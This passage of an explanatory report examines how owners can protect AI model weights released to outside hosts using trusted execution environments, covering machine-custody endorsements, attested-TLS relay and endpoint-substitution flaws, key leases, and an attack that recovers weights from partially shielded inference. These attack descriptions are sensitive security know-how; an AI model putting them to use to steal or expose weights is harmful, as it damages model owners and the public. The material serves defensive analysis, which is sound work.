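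In *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, Benny_Intel announced a first tool that could only extract the IDs. By July 2026 Intel had also published tools for signing and checking endorsements. The Ethereum forum post, written before those tools were ready, found no such endorsement from Google for its confidential VMs or from mid-sized hosting companies such as OVH.

The table compares POE with the alternatives, following the forum post and *TEE Anchor*.

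| Evidence of custody | Who vouches for the machine | Hardware covered | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow-list | The weight owner | Any processor with an ID in its attestation | Some blockchain networks use one |
| POE | The machine's owner or its agent | Intel SGX and TDX | Intel has published the tools |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation, for its own machines | Intel, AMD and Arm | Prototype |
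| AMD's loaded key (VLEK) | A cloud company registered with AMD | AMD SEV-SNP | Meant for cloud companies only |
| Azure's signature | Microsoft | Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP in Azure | In use |
| AWS Nitro's signature | Amazon | Amazon's own system, without memory encryption | In use |
| Proof of Cloud | An alliance of organisations | Processors its members have verified | Only human inspection works so far |

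AMD's loaded key replaces the chip's own attestation key with one that AMD derives for a particular cloud company, so the signature shows whose machine it is. Proof of Cloud is meant for operators that cannot or will not sign anything. Its members check where a processor is, and a majority must approve each new entry in a shared register.

The alliance's specification also has a higher level, not yet in operation, based on Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA). According to *Mind the Gap*, a post by DCEA's designers, DCEA combines evidence from the chip's manufacturer with evidence from the data centre's operator. The operator's evidence comes from a TPM, a separate security module. *TEE Anchor* objects that researchers have broken TPMs too, and that requiring one adds another component that can fail. *TEE Anchor*'s own method uses only certificates and adds about five milliseconds to each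 check.

All of these suit a release to a cloud company better than a release to a customer's own premises. On those premises, the customer owns the machine and would sign the endorsement, but the weight owner does not trust the customer. The weight owner would need its own inspector or an independent witness, and the customer could still open the machine afterward.

### Connections diverted to another machine

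A 2026 finding about TLS, the protocol that secures most internet connections, shows what can go wrong when a service checks the software but not the machine. A server normally proves its name with a certificate, but in some forms of attested TLS it sends an attestation instead.

*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analyses two of these protocols, one of them Intel's, and finds that neither verifies the server's identity. An attacker can therefore divert a connection to any server that runs the same software in a TEE. An attacker who compromises one such TEE anywhere in the world may be able to use it against every connection that relies on the protocol.

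The same thing can happen in a release of weights. Suppose an owner wants to send K to a server in a guarded data centre. The approved software contains no secrets, so an attacker can run it on their own server with an interposer on the memory. If the policy checks only the software, firmware and processor type, the attacker's server passes with a genuine attestation, and the service encrypts K to it.

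A service that asks for a separate endorsement of a machine's location has to compare the chip IDs in the endorsement and the attestation, and refuse the request if they differ. Otherwise, an attacker could send their own machine's attestation with a guarded machine's endorsement, since endorsements are often public.

*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes the general problem as endpoint substitution. A secret goes to a receiver that the policy accepts but whose data the attacker can read, while the genuine service keeps working, so nothing looks wrong. The attacker can use a live TEE that passes the policy, as in the example above, or copy the secrets a genuine TEE uses to receive messages and use those secrets on another computer.

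The copying method also lets an attacker relay a genuine machine's attestation over a different connection. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) examined seven ways of tying an attestation to a connection during TLS's opening exchange and proved them all insecure. The flaw, listed as CVE-2026-33697, has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, compared with 5.9 for Fabricked. In September 2026, Sardar and colleagues still considered two products vulnerable: Contrast from Edgeless Systems, and a Meta system that SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) identifies as Private Processing for WhatsApp.

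To carry out the relay attack, an attacker needs a private key from the genuine TEE or from its attestation system. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's release sequence, the service encrypts K to a public key inside the signed attestation, so an attacker who only relays messages cannot decrypt it. The attack is a greater risk for services that encrypt secrets only with TLS.

Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues recommend sending the attestation after the opening exchange, when it can be tied to a secret that only the two ends of the connection share. The company Privasys switched its products to this method in September 2026. Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* accepts the finding but stresses that the researchers broke a way of constructing the protocol, not the hardware or attestation. That is fair, so developers can fix the relay attack in software. But even with a better protocol, whoever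 releases the weights cannot tell a guarded server from one in a laboratory unless somebody has recorded where each chip is.

*TEE Anchor* argues that its organisational certificates reduce both dangers, because a diverted connection does little harm if it can only reach another machine in a secure building. This assumes that the TEE fails only through physical attacks. The paper treats software flaws as either visible in the attestation or, if still unknown, impossible to remedy. For weights, the unknown flaws matter most, and a custody check does not stop a host from exploiting one through its own control software.

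### Fewer machines and stricter versions

As with Secret Network's nodes, each extra machine that holds the weights adds to the risk of a leak. If each machine independently has a 1% chance of leaking them, releasing the weights to five machines instead of a hundred cuts the chance of a leak from about 63% to 5%. The forum post contrasts keeping a secret with checking a computation's result, where extra operators help because one honest operator can detect a false answer. Extra operators make a shared secret less safe, since any dishonest one can reveal it.

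Releasing the weights to fewer hosts lowers the risk from intruders and careless staff, but it also means fewer customers. It helps much less if one of the remaining hosts wants to steal the model. An owner gets most of the benefit by releasing to its most trusted hosts first.

Requiring a strict minimum version takes less effort. It excludes machines with published flaws and sometimes, as it could have with Fabricked, machines with flaws that are not yet public. It does not protect against flaws that nobody has reported or that no update can repair.

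### Key leases

A lease is a time limit like the one in the Weight Custody Manifest. To keep running the model, the approved software must renew the lease by producing a new attestation.

Leases limit how long a VM that is already running when a flaw becomes public can keep running. On the host that received a model 184 days before Intel disclosed the flaws in recovery 21, a VM without a lease might run for months after the owner stopped releasing the key. A 24-hour lease stops the VM within a day of the owner's refusal, so if the owner refuses on the day of disclosure, the exposure window lasts at most 185 days. This protects against an intruder who learns of the flaw from the announcement and has not yet used it.

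A lease cannot stop a host that has already copied the key, K, from running the model. The approved software enforces the time limit, but K does not expire. The host can decrypt its stored ciphertext on an ordinary computer and run the model with a program that does not require renewal. Shortening the lease to an hour or a minute would not change this, because the host needs to copy the 32-byte key only once.

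Very short leases also conflict with Pattern Labs and Anthropic's advice to keep the key release service offline except when a machine has to load the model. A service that renews leases every hour has to stay online. The owner can avoid the conflict by using a separate renewal service that checks attestations but does not hold K. Renewals should not resend K, since each delivery gives a hostile host another chance to intercept it. The software also needs a clock that the host cannot set back.

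### Not leaving the ciphertext with the host

In the usual design the host stores C, so a thief who obtains K later can decrypt the weights immediately. The owner can instead keep C on its own server and send it straight to the TEE each time the model starts, encrypted again under a temporary session key, k. The host's network then carries only:

S = Enc(k, C)

The host can record S but cannot decrypt it with K alone. If the two sides agree on a new k for each session and erase it afterwards, someone who steals K next year cannot decrypt a recording made this year. This largely removes the "harvest now, decrypt later" risk, as long as the TEE does not save C to the host's disk.

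It does not protect against an attack while the TEE is running, because a host that can read protected memory then can take both k and K, or the weights themselves.

Someone with a forged attestation could also request the whole stream from the owner's server. But they would have to download a terabyte, which takes about 2.2 hours at one gigabit per second, whereas a host that stores C needs only a 32-byte key. The owner's server would record the extra copy going out, and the owner would have some chance of cutting the connection before the download finished.

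However, honest hosts have to wait for the same download after every restart. A connection ten times faster would cut the wait to about 13 minutes. A customer whose machines have no outside connection could not use this method.

### Keeping part of the model back

An owner could run some of the model's layers on its own servers and release only the rest, so that a thief at the host would get an incomplete model. But the host would have to send intermediate results to the owner for every piece of text the model produces, which slows the model down and takes information derived from the customer's data off the premises. This removes much of the reason for running the model there. A host with most of the layers could also try to train replacements for the missing ones.

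Another approach sends the whole model to the host in scrambled form and keeps only the unscrambling secret in a TEE. An ordinary GPU does most of the computation, using the scrambled weights. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) showed how a host can defeat a common version of this design.

In that design, the TEE hides the values it sends to the GPU by adding a random mask and shuffling them. Leaving out the shuffle, let a be the values, m the mask and V the weights of one layer. The GPU returns (a + m)V, and the TEE subtracts the mask's effect:

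(a + m)V − mV = aV

For a new random mask, calculating mV would take the TEE about as much work as calculating aV itself, so handing the work to the GPU would save nothing. Designers therefore prepare a small set of masks, m₁ to mₜ, and calculate their effects when the system starts. Each later mask is a random mixture of these:

m = α₁m₁ + α₂m₂ + … + αₜmₜ

The mixtures look random, but they can vary in only t independent directions, while the values they hide vary in thousands. The host can see all traffic between the TEE and the GPU, so after enough requests it can identify the t directions, work out the secret shuffle and recover the weights.

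Saini and colleagues recovered one layer's secrets from the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 in about six minutes, and the attack scales to models with 405 billion weights. They assumed a TEE with no flaws, so better hardware would not have stopped them. Using a fresh mask each time would stop the attack but bring back the slow calculation. The result does not apply to an owner that runs the missing layers on its own servers, but it is a strong reason not to count on partial shielding as a second defence behind a confidential GPU.

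### Releasing to customers' premises

Some owners will judge that the commercial gain justifies the risk. Besides customers who must keep their data on their own machines, Saini and colleagues mention makers of cars and robots that cannot wait for a remote server to answer. In simple terms, a release pays if:

R > p × L

where R is the extra profit, p the chance of a theft and L the loss if one happens. If R is $20 million and L is $1 billion, the release pays as long as p is below 2%. L also shrinks quickly for many models, since free ones now match the best closed models within months.

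This argument is sound for a model whose theft would mainly cost its owner money. Its weak point is p, which nobody can measure and which rises for every host with the same processor when a new attack appears. L also leaves out any harm a thief does to other people, so a company that counts only its own losses will release dangerous models too readily.

### Releasing only to trusted sites

Other owners would release weights only to data centres whose guards and staff they trust. Intel and AMD don't promise protection against attacks through the memory bus, and Chuang and colleagues likewise conclude that users "must ensure they trust their cloud". A large cloud company would also risk a great deal by stealing from customers. Dionna Glaze, a former Google engineer quoted in the forum post, argued that ordering staff to do so makes no business sense, because a single whistleblower could destroy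 the business.

That reasoning is weaker against governments. According to the post, the United States issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023, which are demands for records that the recipient may not tell its customer about. The author also speculates that a government could obtain a chip's keys from its manufacturer and combine them with the cloud company's access to the machine.

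Trusted sites are a sensible minimum for a valuable model, because they keep most attackers from getting close enough to the hardware to attach the $159 interposer. They do not help customers who must run the model in their own buildings, and the cloud company can still use its own software to exploit flaws like Fabricked.

### Keeping the most capable models at home

The strictest position is that some models should stay on machines their developer controls. Current products do not meet RAND's conditions for its top two security levels, which supports this position. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that requiring the encryption key to stay inside the TEE in effect requires the key release service to run there too. They add that at these levels an owner may want to hide the weights even from its own staff, from the start of training. In that case, confidential computing adds to the guards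 and locks that protect a model inside its developer's buildings.

Later work builds on RAND's highest security level, SL5. More than 50 participants are developing a standard meant to withstand the most capable states, covering digital and physical attacks, insiders and suppliers (Institute for Security and Technology, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*). Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a version in May 2026, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. Hardware on sale falls short of SL5, partly because NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depend on a CPU's TEE to isolate their memory and verify their code.

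RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes purpose-built sites for running trained models, with one-way data links, fixed software and tightly restricted physical access. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and trials, but acknowledges that these restrictions make them unsuitable for general use. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* reports on a less demanding European specification, which includes model encryption, confidential computing and separation between users who share an accelerator.

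An owner that keeps a model on its own hardware loses some customers, and insiders or intruders can still steal the model. But the owner avoids giving the machine, the ciphertext and unlimited time to a party it does not trust. This is the best-supported choice for a model with dangerous abilities, because a release cannot be undone, and an owner that waits can still release the model once defenders have prepared or free models have caught up.
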